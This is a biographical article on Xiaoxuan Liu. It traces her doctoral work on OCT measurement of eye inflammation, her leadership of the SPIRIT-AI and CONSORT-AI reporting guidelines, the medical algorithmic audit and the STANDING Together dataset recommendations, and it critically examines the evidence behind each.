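# Xiaoxuan Liu: from ophthalmology training to evaluating medical AI

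## Medical training and a doctorate on measuring eye inflammation

Xiaoxuan Liu, also known as Xiao Liu, is a British-trained doctor and researcher who studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) for medical use. She led the development of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, the 2020 checklists of what researchers must disclose when they plan and report clinical trials of AI, and has since advised regulators and moved into industry. A claim that a program reads scans as well as a doctor is only as reliable as the study behind it, and much of Liu's work specifies what such a study needs. She came to this problem from eye medicine, during a doctorate on whether one fairly simple eye test works, which proved hard to show.

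Liu trained almost entirely in and around Birmingham. She studied medicine at the University of Birmingham from 2010 to 2015, according to her staff profile there, *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD*. She then worked as a foundation doctor, a new graduate in supervised practice, at University Hospitals Birmingham and at Sandwell and West Birmingham Hospitals. She specialised in ophthalmology, which she practised in the West Midlands deanery, the regional training body. During her doctorate she held an honorary research fellowship in London with the AI hub at Moorfields Eye Hospital's reading centre, according to *Dr Xiao Liu*, a short biography from HDR UK, the national health-data institute.

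Liu's doctorate ran from 2017 to 2021, with funding from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The supervisors were Alastair Denniston and David Moore in Birmingham and Pearse Keane at University College London. Denniston, a uveitis specialist, later worked with Liu on standards for AI trials. Denniston and Keane had helped invent the technique that Liu set out to test.

### Uveitis and the haze scale

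Uveitis is a group of diseases in which the inside of the eye is inflamed. It accounts for roughly 10% to 15% of blindness in the developed world. Doctors treat it by reducing the inflammation, so they need to know how much there is and whether treatment is working. A bad estimate can lead to too little or too much treatment.

One of the main signs is vitreous haze, a clouding of the clear gel that fills most of the eye, caused by inflammatory cells and protein getting into the gel. To grade the haze, a doctor looks through the gel at the back of the eye and compares how blurred it appears with a set of standard photographs. The usual scale, from the US National Eye Institute, has six grades: 0, 0.5+, 1+, 2+, 3+ and 4+. At 0.5+ the edge of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, looks slightly blurred, and at 4+ the haze hides the back of the eye.

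*Noninvasive Instrument-based Tests for Detecting and Measuring Vitreous Inflammation in Uveitis* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the problems with this grading. Each grade is one person's impression. The steps are wide and uneven, and the scale separates eyes poorly at the low end, where early treatment depends on it most. Even experienced specialists agree only moderately. When pairs of them graded haze in the same 202 eyes, their exact agreement had a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting grades one step apart as agreement raised the kappa to 0.75.

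This weakness also affects drug trials, because American and European regulators accept the haze scale as a measure of disease activity. Montesano, Way and colleagues, including Liu, pointed this out in *Optimizing OCT acquisition parameters for assessments of vitreous haze* (2018). *Pharmacotherapy for non-infectious uveitis* (2025) describes HURON, a trial of a steroid implant in 229 patients. The main outcome was the share of eyes at grade 0 after eight weeks, which was 47% with the higher dose, 36% with the lower dose and 12% with a sham procedure. A coarse scale can detect an effect that large, but it might miss a smaller one that is still useful.

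### The OCTAVE study

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) is a quick, non-invasive scan that uses light to make cross-section images of the eye. Eye clinics use it mostly for the retina, but the images also show some of the vitreous gel, which scatters more light back to the scanner when it is cloudy. In *Objective measurement of vitreous inflammation using optical coherence tomography*, Keane, Karampelas and colleagues (2014) measured this effect by dividing the brightness of the vitreous by the brightness of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the retina. In a study of 60 eyes, the ratio was 0.150 in eyes with haze and 0.0767 in eyes without it, and its correlation with doctors' grades was 0.566.

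The pigment layer was an unreliable denominator because disease can disrupt it, which changes the ratio even if the vitreous has not changed. For the main doctoral study, OCTAVE (OCT Assisted Vitreous Evaluation), the team compared the vitreous with the whole scan instead. Earlier studies had also used scans that clinics already had on file, whereas the OCTAVE team fixed the scanning protocol before recruiting patients.

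Liu, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *OCT Assisted Quantification of Vitreous Inflammation in Uveitis*, enrolled 119 people in Birmingham between January 2018 and December 2019. Of these, 41 were healthy, 32 had uveitis without haze and 46 had uveitis with haze. One patient had grade 4+ haze so dense that the scanner could not produce an image, which left 118 eyes, one per person. A technician who did not know the patient's history scanned each eye three times in a row, taking seven horizontal slices through the macula, the centre of the retina, each time. Software then traced the vitreous in every slice and calculated:

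score = log (signal from the vitreous ÷ signal from the whole slice)

The team averaged the seven slices and then the three scans. Denniston examined every uveitis patient and graded the haze without knowing the score, because the team ran the scan analysis only at the end. The vitreous supplies only part of the total signal, so the ratio is below one and its logarithm, the score, is negative. A score closer to zero means a cloudier vitreous.

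Healthy eyes averaged -25.0, uveitic eyes without haze -24.2 and uveitic eyes with haze -22.8. This is the expected order, and the differences from healthy eyes were statistically significant. But the standard deviations were 1.77, 1.46 and 1.87, about as large as the gaps between the groups. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers -26.8 to -23.2 in healthy eyes and -24.7 to -20.9 in hazy ones, so a score of -24 is unremarkable in either. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen hazy eye would score higher than a random healthy eye about 80% of the time, and higher than a random uveitic eye without haze about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore useful for comparing groups of patients, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether an individual patient needs more steroid.

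The smallest gap, the 0.8 between healthy eyes and uveitic eyes without haze, is more doubtful than the others. Only the uveitis patients had drops to widen their pupils, and Liu and colleagues list poor dilation among the things that can disturb the reading, so some of the gap may be unrelated to inflammation.

Splitting the uveitic eyes by grade makes the picture less tidy:

| Haze grade | Eyes | Median score | Agreement of the three scans (95% interval) |
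|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | -24.6 | 0.83 (0.75–0.89) |
| 0.5+ | 25 | -23.1 | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) |
| 1+ | 13 | -22.5 | 0.89 (0.78–0.95) |
| 2+ | 4 | -23.0 | 0.79 (0.46–0.94) |
| 3+ | 3 | -23.3 | 0.93 (0.72–0.99) |

The median score rises up to grade 1+ and then falls, although Liu and colleagues describe the score as increasing with each grade. Their tests support only the claim that eyes in every grade scored higher than healthy eyes. Only four eyes were graded 2+ and three 3+, so chance alone could explain the fall, and the study cannot establish how the score changes in badly inflamed eyes. The patients came from a routine follow-up clinic, where most had stable disease, and the team found few severe cases even though it chose each patient's inflamed eye.

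Repeatability was the strongest result. The last column of the table gives the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between eyes rather than between scans of the same eye. It was 0.79 in healthy eyes and at least that in every grade of haze, though the interval for the four eyes at 2+ is very wide. But one operator took all three scans of each eye at a single visit. OCTAVE did not measure how much the score varies between visits when the eye has not changed, which a doctor following a patient over months needs to know.

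The link with eyesight was more modest than Liu's thesis suggests. After adjustment for age, cataract and macular thickness, the score was associated with visual acuity (P = 0.04), though the lower end of the 95% interval (0.003 to 0.145) was barely above zero. The doctor's haze grades were not associated with acuity. Liu writes in the thesis that the scan could predict acuity where the standard method could not. But the P value for the group graded 2+ and above was 0.07, from seven eyes, and the difference between 0.04 and 0.07 is too small to support a claim that one method is better than the other.

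Cataract is a more practical worry because a clouded lens also scatters light. Eyes with cataract had higher scores at the same grade of haze (P = 0.03), and about a third of the uveitis patients had one. Both chronic inflammation and the steroids that treat it cause cataracts, so a patient's score could rise over the years because of the lens while the gel stayed the same. The scan also covers only a patch of about 5.9 by 1.5 millimetres at the back of the eye and can miss haze elsewhere. According to the plain-language summary in the Health Research Authority's *OCT Assisted Vitreous Evaluation (OCTAVE)*, the measurement "was variable and sometimes gave unexpected measurements".

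### The missing reference test

A reference test is the accepted measure against which researchers judge a new one. For vitreous haze, it is the doctor's grade, which the scan is supposed to improve on. When an eye has a high scan score and a low grade, either the scan or the doctor may be wrong, and the data cannot show which. For this reason, Liu's thesis, *Quantifying ocular inflammation in uveitis using optical coherence tomography* (2021), leaves open whether the overlap between grades comes from noise in the scan or from unreliable grading. She concludes overall that the lack of a reliable reference test has held back the validation of every instrument for measuring inflammation in uveitis, including OCT.

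Random error in a scan or a doctor's grade lowers the correlation between them, even when both track the same real haze. If the scan's reliability is 0.8 and the doctor's is 0.5, and they differ only through random error, the correlation will be √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. In their 2020 review, Liu and colleagues screened 7,122 records and found only three OCT studies that reported a correlation with doctors' grades, with values from 0.53 to 0.60. Such values could come from a good scan compared with poor grades or a mediocre scan compared with better ones. Correlation with doctors' grades also can't show that a new test is better than the doctor, because every correct disagreement counts against the test.

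The situation was no better at the front of the eye, where doctors count inflammatory cells in the fluid behind the cornea. In *Instrument-based Tests for Measuring Anterior Chamber Cells in Uveitis* (2019), Liu, Solebo and colleagues found that researchers had compared their instruments with several different grading systems. One team had altered a 1959 system and, when Liu's group asked why, replied that the uveitis specialist preferred the altered version.

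More direct measures of inflammation are invasive. A surgeon could remove some vitreous for a laboratory to measure its cells and protein, but this is too risky for the eye to do routinely. Fluorophotometry, which tracks an injected dye as it leaks into the eye, is rarely used. That leaves indirect evidence, such as whether the score falls after treatment and whether it correlates with other signs of inflammation and with vision. Liu and colleagues suggested collecting some of this evidence during uveitis drug trials. Most of these trials already take OCT scans and haze grades at each visit, so researchers could calculate the score without affecting treatment.

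### Where OCT measurement stands now

A different group, Alhelaly, Soylu and colleagues (2026), has since calculated a similar ratio of vitreous to whole image, without the logarithm, in *OCT-Based Evaluation of Vitreous Haze*. They used scans of 267 eyes of 147 patients from the FAST trial, which tested drugs meant to spare patients from steroids. The median ratio fell from 0.43 at the start to 0.39 at six months and stayed there at twelve. The ratio tracked the haze grades and was associated with visual acuity, so both findings from Birmingham held up in a larger set of patients followed over time. The problem with cataract also recurred. Individual eyes varied as much as before. An improvement of two haze grades went with an average fall of 0.07 in the ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the changes followed a bell curve, around a third of the eyes that improved by two grades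 would show no fall. The ratio may be good enough for a trial that averages over many patients, but not yet for assessing one patient.

Similarly, Saturno, Gagliardi and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Vitreous Inflammation in Uveitis*, regard OCT as a real step towards objective measurement but conclude that no single method captures inflammation across the whole vitreous. OCT images too little of the vitreous, inflammatory material can sink below the scanned area depending on the patient's position, and scanners and software differ.

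Saturno and colleagues also cover AI systems that grade haze from images, which have the same reference-test problem. One system that reads OCT scans reached 86% accuracy against expert grading. Another, which uses wide-angle photographs, detected inflammation with 91% sensitivity and 89% specificity but put eyes in the right grade only 61% of the time. It is unclear how much of the remaining 39% is due to the software's errors and how much to the graders'. Saturno and colleagues add that most such systems were developed on small, selected sets of patients, and that many lack external validation, a test on data from outside the set used to build them.

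In 2017 and 2018, journals such as *Nature* and *JAMA* were publishing prominent papers on medical AI. Liu, who was evaluating a diagnostic test for her doctorate, noticed methodological problems in them. "I kind of stumbled into it," she told Nicole Lim of MEDICUS, the magazine of the Duke-NUS medical school in Singapore, in 2024. She began to read the papers more closely and to discuss what she found with other researchers. The HDR UK biography from those years already lists "algorithms as tests" among her interests.

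## The partnership with Alastair Denniston and standards for AI trials

Liu worked on these problems with Alastair Denniston, then her doctoral supervisor. Denniston qualified as a doctor at Cambridge in 1997, trained in general medicine before moving to ophthalmology, and wrote his own doctorate on immune cells in the eye. He became a consultant at University Hospitals Birmingham in 2012 and took up the University of Birmingham's chair of regulatory science and innovation in 2024, according to the university's *Professor Alastair Denniston MA MRCP FRCOphth PhD*. He also chairs a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the biographical note to his *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*.

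Liu and Denniston's early papers together were on ordinary eye medicine. In *Patent foramen ovale presenting as visual loss* (2016), Liu, Calvert and colleagues, including Denniston and Pearse Keane, wrote about blockage of a retinal artery, which is rare in a healthy young patient and can be a sign of a small opening between the chambers of the heart. Their joint work turned to AI with *Time to regenerate* (2018), a short essay in which Liu, Keane and Denniston urged the medical profession to prepare the next generation of doctors to work alongside it. By 2019 all three were working on two systematic reviews, one of instruments that count cells in inflamed eyes and one of AI that reads medical images. Both reviews used much the same method, which was to collect the studies of a new test and find out what the researchers had compared it with.

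Liu and Denniston started the AI & Digital Health Group that year. It works across the university and its partner hospital trust, University Hospitals Birmingham, and they still led it together in late 2024, according to Liu's University of Birmingham profile. The group is now called Bright, and Denniston leads it alone, according to Bright's *Responsible innovation in health and care*.

### The 2019 review of AI against health professionals

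*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), by Liu, Faes and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, was one of the group's first papers. Deep learning, the kind of AI behind most image-reading software, learns patterns from large numbers of examples. The team searched for studies from January 2012 to June 2019 that compared such software with health professionals at detecting any disease from medical images. They found 31,587 records, of which 82 qualified. Only 25 of these included external validation, and only 14 of those 25 tested the software and the professionals on the same sample.

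The team pooled sensitivity and specificity from the 14 studies. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Deep learning had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. At these rates, among 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, deep learning would find 174 cases and wrongly flag 60 healthy people, while the professionals would find about 173 cases and wrongly flag 76.

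The team called the software and the professionals equivalent, but warned in the same abstract that few studies had compared them properly. The warning matters more than the finding of equivalence, partly because the pooled figures were imprecise. The 95% interval for the software's specificity ran from 85.1% to 96.4%, which means between 29 and 119 false alarms among the 800 healthy people, and the interval for the professionals was even wider. A clinic would notice a much smaller difference than that. The team also used only the most accurate result from each study. When researchers test several versions of their software, the best score is more likely to owe something to luck.

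The 14 studies also had little in common. Paul Leeson, an Oxford cardiologist, pointed out that the reviewers had to combine unrelated medical problems and types of imaging. His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*, a collection of experts' remarks for journalists. An average across such a mixture does not describe any particular system. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, noted that many of the studies did not give the professionals information they would have had in a real clinic, which makes the human score too low. Curtis also said that fewer than one in a thousand published studies had been good enough to use. That is too harsh, because a database search also returns papers that were never meant to compare software with people. Of the 82 that were, 14 were good enough, or about one in six, which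 is still poor.

Even accurate pooled figures would not show how a system performs in screening, where disease is usually much rarer than in the example above. If only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same software finds 17 of them but also flags about 74 healthy people, so four in five of the people it flags are healthy.

The review is now a record of image-reading software up to the middle of 2019. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, asked at the time what AI would "actually add to clinical practice", and later research has moved towards that question. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics*, pooled 25 studies of clinicians reading images with and without AI. Sensitivity was 88% with AI and 83% without it, and specificity was 88% and 86%. These figures still only measure how well clinicians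 read images in tests. In a randomised trial, researchers go further by assigning people by chance to care with or without the AI and comparing what happens to them.

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) found 65 randomised trials of AI from the two years after September 2020. In 41, the AI assisted a person instead of acting alone. The largest group, 13 trials, tested software that highlights suspicious spots while a doctor passes a camera through the gut. Most of the 65 were small, with a median of 186 participants, and 39 took place at a single centre. The trials addressed a better question than the 2019 studies did, but many were too small in scale to settle it for other hospitals.

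### Making SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Poor reporting was one of the main complaints in the 2019 review, and Liu and Denniston set out to fix it in AI trials while there were still few of them. "We needed a way to cut through the hype," Denniston said when the results came out, according to Pearson's *Healthcare AI researchers have new guidance for speeding lab-to-clinic turnaround*.

They built on two checklists that medical journals already used. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT covers the report they write at the end. Neither dealt with problems specific to AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the four stages of work on the additions for AI.

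The team first reviewed the evidence. In May 2019 it searched the main US trial registry and found 316 AI trials, of which 62 had finished and seven had published results. Liu, Samantha Cruz Rivera, Melanie Calvert and Denniston, who ran the project day to day, checked those seven for details that readers would need but the existing checklists did not cover. They also drew on the 2019 review. After consulting a steering group and 19 other experts, they had 29 candidate items.

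The team then ran a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates the same proposals over several rounds. They invited 169 people, including doctors, statisticians, patients, regulators, journal editors and company staff. The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91. Respondents rated the importance of each item from 1 to 9 and proposed 12 more items.

In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days to discuss all 41 items and vote on them anonymously. An item needed 80% of the vote to pass. One on how researchers had handled poor-quality or missing input data failed with 77%, then passed with 97% after a long discussion and a change of wording. Finally, 34 people piloted the draft checklists, which led only to clearer wording.

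Three journals published the guidelines in September 2020. Liu is the first author of CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT, and the second author of SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to SPIRIT (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). The two lists are nearly the same, except that SPIRIT-AI also requires a protocol to describe the existing evidence for the AI system.

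Informed people agreed on the items, but their agreement does not show that they picked the right ones. With seven published trials to learn from, they had to guess at some of what would go wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted standards in place early because commercial and scientific interest was so strong. They also left out systems that keep learning after release, because participants at the meeting knew of no real examples in healthcare.

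SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI apply to trials, but most of the studies that had disappointed Liu in 2019 tested accuracy. Other guidelines cover accuracy studies and the stages between those and trials. Liu contributed to three of these guidelines, according to her University of Birmingham profile. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD+AI is for studies that build or check prediction models, and DECIDE-AI is for the first small-scale use of a decision-support system with real patients.

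### Four items in an imaginary eye-screening trial

Suppose a company makes software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Researchers randomly assign 2,000 people with diabetes to have their photographs checked by the software or by the usual human graders. Specialists then examine everyone. In the software group, 100 of the 1,000 people have the disease, and the researchers report that the software found 91% of cases.

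Reporting poor-quality input data, the item that nearly failed in Birmingham, could greatly change that result. Suppose 150 of the photographs were too blurred for the software to read, many because of cataract, which also disturbed the scans in Liu's doctorate, and 25 of the 100 people with the disease were in this group. The 91% would then mean that the software found 68 of the other 75, or only 68% of everyone with the disease. The clinic could refer everyone with an unreadable photograph to a specialist, which would raise the total to 93 but would also send 125 people without the disease to hospital. Under CONSORT-AI, the researchers have to disclose how many images were unusable and what happened to those patients.

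They also have to name the version of the software and explain any change during the trial. If the company updated it halfway through, the 91% might combine 32 cases out of 37 for the old version with 36 out of 38 for the new one. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, but without the version numbers a reader would not know to look for it. A hospital also would not know whether the product on sale three years later is the one used in the trial.

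Another item concerns how the software's output affected decisions. In a trial, the software might give a probability of disease, with one clinic referring patients at 50% and another at 80%, and nurses at both allowed to overrule it. Such a trial tests the software together with the thresholds and the nurses' judgment, so a hospital that installs only the software cannot expect the same result.

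The item on errors requires researchers to report any analysis of the system's mistakes, or explain why they did none. The software missed seven of the 75 cases it could read. If five of the seven came from one model of camera, clinics with that camera should probably not use the software yet, regardless of its overall sensitivity.

### Whether trials follow the guideline

Martindale and colleagues checked their 65 trials against all 51 items of CONSORT-AI, 37 from the original checklist and 14 on AI. The median trial met 90% of them, so a typical report fell short on about five items, and some of the usual gaps are serious. Only 20% of the reports met the item on the software version, and 42% met the item on whether and how others could access the system or its code. Only 31% met the older CONSORT item on access to the full trial protocol.

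The marking was also fairly generous. An item that did not apply to a trial counted as met, and the reviewers did not require the abstract to state the type of AI model, although the checklist does. Liu, the senior author, was one of the two people who scored the AI items, so a main author of the guideline was helping to judge its uptake. Her knowledge of what each item meant was an advantage, and her role is less of a worry because the conclusions were not flattering.

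It is unclear how much CONSORT-AI contributed to the 90%. Only ten of the 65 reports mentioned using it. Their median was 96%, against 84% for the 41 reports that mentioned no guideline, but careful researchers are more likely to use a checklist and would also tend to report well without one. The study did not compare these trials with any from before 2020, and later trials did no better than earlier ones.

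Journals gave researchers little reason to use CONSORT-AI. The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals, of which only three explicitly endorsed it, two by requiring it and one by recommending it. In comparison, 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

A newer count covers generative AI, which produces text or other content and was rare in medicine when CONSORT-AI came out. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of 73 trials published up to April 2026. Nearly all the trials tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Only nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI.

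| What the report should state | Martindale and colleagues: trials to September 2022 | Ko and colleagues: trials to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Handling of poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |
| Requirements for input data | 74% | 4% |
| How the AI fitted into the trial setting | 98% | 28% |

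The large falls in the table do not show that reporting collapsed, because Ko and colleagues marked more strictly. They split each item into several questions, gave credit only if a report answered all that applied, and left out items that did not apply instead of counting them as met. Even so, the figure for reporting the software version was slightly higher than in 2024, so practice may have improved a little. It remains poor, which matters because 45 of the 74 reports used models from the GPT family, and a company can change the model behind a product name.

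The checklist is part of the problem. Its developers had mostly scans and diagnoses in mind, and it is not obvious what poor-quality input means when a patient types a vague question into a chatbot. Martindale and colleagues had already found it difficult to define an error in AI-delivered therapy. Ko and colleagues add that CONSORT-AI omits things that can change a language model's answers, such as the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. They want a version for generative AI. That seems right, although it would not excuse the reports that failed to name the model version, which CONSORT-AI already covers.

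The gaps often appear in the protocol, before the trial begins. A 2025 review, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, covered 19 trial reports and 21 protocols and found the same omissions in both: details of the input data, plans for analysing errors, and access to the system or its code.

Journals have also been slow to adopt these standards. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of July 2025, only one of the top 100 neurology journals required CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. Yet 97 had rules on AI in their instructions to authors, mostly about using it to write papers. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found a similar pattern, with only one journal requiring any reporting guideline for AI research.

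### Good reporting and good trials

A trial can meet every item on the checklist and still be bad. The researchers in the imaginary eye study could disclose the blurred photographs, the software update and the seven missed cases, and still have recruited too few people or measured something that doesn't matter to patients. Martindale and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in the 65 trials they reviewed, so we can't tell from their 90% figure how many of the results are trustworthy.

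Liu's answer is that the guidelines were never meant to settle this. In a 2026 interview, she described them as tools for transparency rather than prescriptions, according to the summary of the NEJM AI podcast episode *Beyond the Hype*. Researchers can choose their own methods, but under the checklist they must report those choices so that others can judge them. This is a fair account of what a checklist can do, and more modest than some of the early publicity. Liu had said on HDR UK's project page, *Improving the quality of evidence of clinical trials for AI interventions*, that the guidelines would help ensure that AI trials had "the highest level of evidence" behind them, but a reporting guideline cannot ensure that on its own.

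Reporting guidance may improve some trials indirectly, mainly through SPIRIT-AI. A team that has to write down in advance how it will handle unreadable photographs must first decide how to handle them, and an ethics committee or funder can object while there is still time to change the plan. CONSORT-AI applies after the trial is over, when an editor can only demand the missing details or reject the paper.

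## Audits, health data and advice to regulators

CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report any analysis of an AI system's errors but does not include a method for doing one. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in *The medical algorithmic audit*. A medical algorithmic audit is a structured search for the ways a medical AI system fails and the patients it fails. Liu and Denniston developed it with two computer scientists, a bioethicist and the Australian radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner. They adapted a procedure that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had designed for organisations checking their own AI.

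AI needs its own kind of check because its mistakes differ from a doctor's. About 60% to 70% of the errors people make in reading scans are failures to see something, for example because the reader found one abnormality and stopped looking. Software searches the whole image every time, but it can learn to rely on the wrong thing. One system for diagnosing skin cancer may have learned to look for the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. A doctor supervising such a system would not expect that mistake, and average accuracy would not reveal it.

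### The audit step by step

The worked example is software that detects hip fractures on x-rays, built by Oakden-Rayner and others in Adelaide. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested it on 400 x-rays from emergency patients, half of them with a fracture. Overall, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen x-ray with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Part of the gap arose because the scoring treated "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a miss. When the team counted those answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

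An audit begins with scoping, in which the auditors write down what the system is for and what good it should do. The hip software was meant to find fractures in the emergency department, so that patients would reach surgery sooner and fewer would need extra scans. The auditors also name any outcome that must never happen, the equivalent of a surgeon operating on the wrong leg.

They then map the system and the care around it, including where the images come from and what happens to a patient if the output is wrong. They list the possible failures and score each for severity, frequency and the chance that someone will catch it in time. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors dropped the third score because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures.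 Engineers usually multiply such scores, which would give a potentially fatal error that happens twice a year the same score as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues use the result only to decide what to examine first, and warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

The next step is to collect documents and data. A datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents, can show that the software was trained on very few patients of a certain kind. Companies can supply one without handing over the data. They rarely let outsiders see their code, but an auditor can learn most of what the code would show by running new cases through the system. Access to the training data is a low priority because deep learning software can make almost no mistakes on that data and still perform badly in a hospital.

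The audit centres on testing. A radiologist reviewed every error in the hip study and repeatedly saw abnormal bones, some deformed by Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled such cases, so the team went back to the x-rays and found six, three of which the software had got wrong. Without those six x-rays, its overall error rate would have been 1.8% instead of 2.5%, so a hospital that tracked only the overall rate would hardly notice the problem.

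With only six cases, the 95% interval for the true error rate in such patients runs from about 12% to 88%. The team picked out the group because errors had already appeared in it, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the result is not statistically reliable and say they were looking for possible dangers. That is reasonable, as long as someone then checks the finding in a larger sample.

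Auditors also test groups chosen in advance, by age and sex or by features of the task, such as the type of fracture or the scanner. The hip software did well in most of these groups. On the nine subtlest fractures, however, its AUC was 0.964 and the radiologists' was 0.982, so its overall advantage may not extend to the fractures hardest to see.

Liu and colleagues also give the example of software for detecting a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the software did best in patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis and worse in the group that mattered most.

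The last kind of test is an attempt to make the system fail by giving it difficult or altered cases. One team did this to software that looked for COVID-19 on chest x-rays, and found that the left and right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead it.

In the final step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the failures, write up what they found and plan the next audit. A developer can retrain the software on more of the cases it gets wrong. A hospital can't retrain it, but can have a doctor check the output, keep some patients away from the software or stop using it. The proposed remedy for the hip software was to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. This works only if staff know about the deformity before the software reads the x-ray. Excluding these patients also denies them any benefit from the software,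 and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such exclusions could create a two-tier service.

### A cut-off that did not travel

The hip study also included external validation on 81 x-rays from Stanford. The AUC was 0.980, and the abstract reports that the software "maintained performance". Yet its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%, so it missed ten of the 40 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say in the discussion that this drop would make the software unusable at Stanford.

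Both statements are true because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The software gives each x-ray a score and reports a fracture if the score is above a cut-off, which the team had set at 0.62. At Stanford the fractures still scored higher than the healthy hips, but many of them scored below 0.62. For the same reason, the software missed one fracture in Adelaide in which the bone was clearly out of place, although its AUC for both moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000.

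Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001 raised the sensitivity at Stanford to 97.4%, with false alarms in five of the 41 healthy hips. The team chose that cut-off after seeing the correct diagnoses, so it might do worse on new patients. Before using the product, a hospital would have to set a cut-off on some of its own x-rays and test it on others.

### Who can carry out an audit

The hip software was an easy case for the method. Oakden-Rayner had helped to build it and had access to the model, the test images and the design documents. Surgery had confirmed about 91% of the fractures in the pool from which the team drew the test images. A hospital that buys a product is unlikely to have all of this. In routine use there may be no record of the right answer for each patient, and the auditor then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as incident reports and complaints from staff.

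Liu and colleagues leave open who should do the audits, because few people have both the clinical and the computing skills. They would like developers and hospitals to do them together, which would help with access, although developers have an interest in what an audit finds. The paper is a proposal with one main example and no evidence that hospitals that audit their AI harm fewer patients.

An audit also depends on what the data contain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could not test whether the hip software worked equally well across ethnic groups, because they had no data on ethnicity.

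### STANDING Together

This gap is common in health data and is one reason Liu started STANDING Together in December 2021, a project on the transparency and diversity of health datasets used for AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), with Liu as last author, sets out the project's recommendations.

Most health datasets come from a few countries, and many record too little about patients to show who is missing. Compilers may put small groups into a category called "other" or delete people who do not fit any category. One system for detecting sudden kidney injury performed worse for women because its training data included too few of them.

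Adding more patients to a dataset does not always reduce bias. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for allocating healthcare that used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Accurate spending records would not have prevented this. The bias came from the developers' choice to predict spending, and they could reduce it by predicting something else.

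For this reason the 29 recommendations have two parts, each for a different group. People who compile datasets should describe what the data contain and where they fall short. People who use the data to build or test AI should look for ways in which the data or their own choices could disadvantage some patients, record those choices, and test how the system performs in different groups, especially those whose health is already worse. Alderman and colleagues argue that every dataset has limitations, so users should value an open account of them and treat its absence as a flaw.

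In such an account of the hip x-rays, the compilers might state that ethnicity data were unavailable and that they had removed 18,981 of the 69,344 images, more than a quarter, because the patient had a metal implant. Hospitals considering the software would then know that it cannot read x-rays from a large share of the people who come in with hip pain, many of whom have had surgery before.

Liu's team developed the recommendations in much the same way as CONSORT-AI was developed. The team drew up 30 draft items from a review of existing standards and a survey, and a Delphi panel voted on them. The first round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and the third, on a single item that had come up late, had 71. A group of 26 people then met to consider 32 items and removed three. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public advised throughout, and the team tried out the drafts on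 existing datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and breast screening.

Alderman and colleagues report that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but that total includes people who responded to a public consultation or were interviewed. The voters came from 25 countries, and turnout fell by 45% between the first two rounds. The team recruited some voters through social media and the project's own website, which probably attracted people who already cared about bias in health data. The panel was still nearly twice the size of the one for CONSORT-AI.

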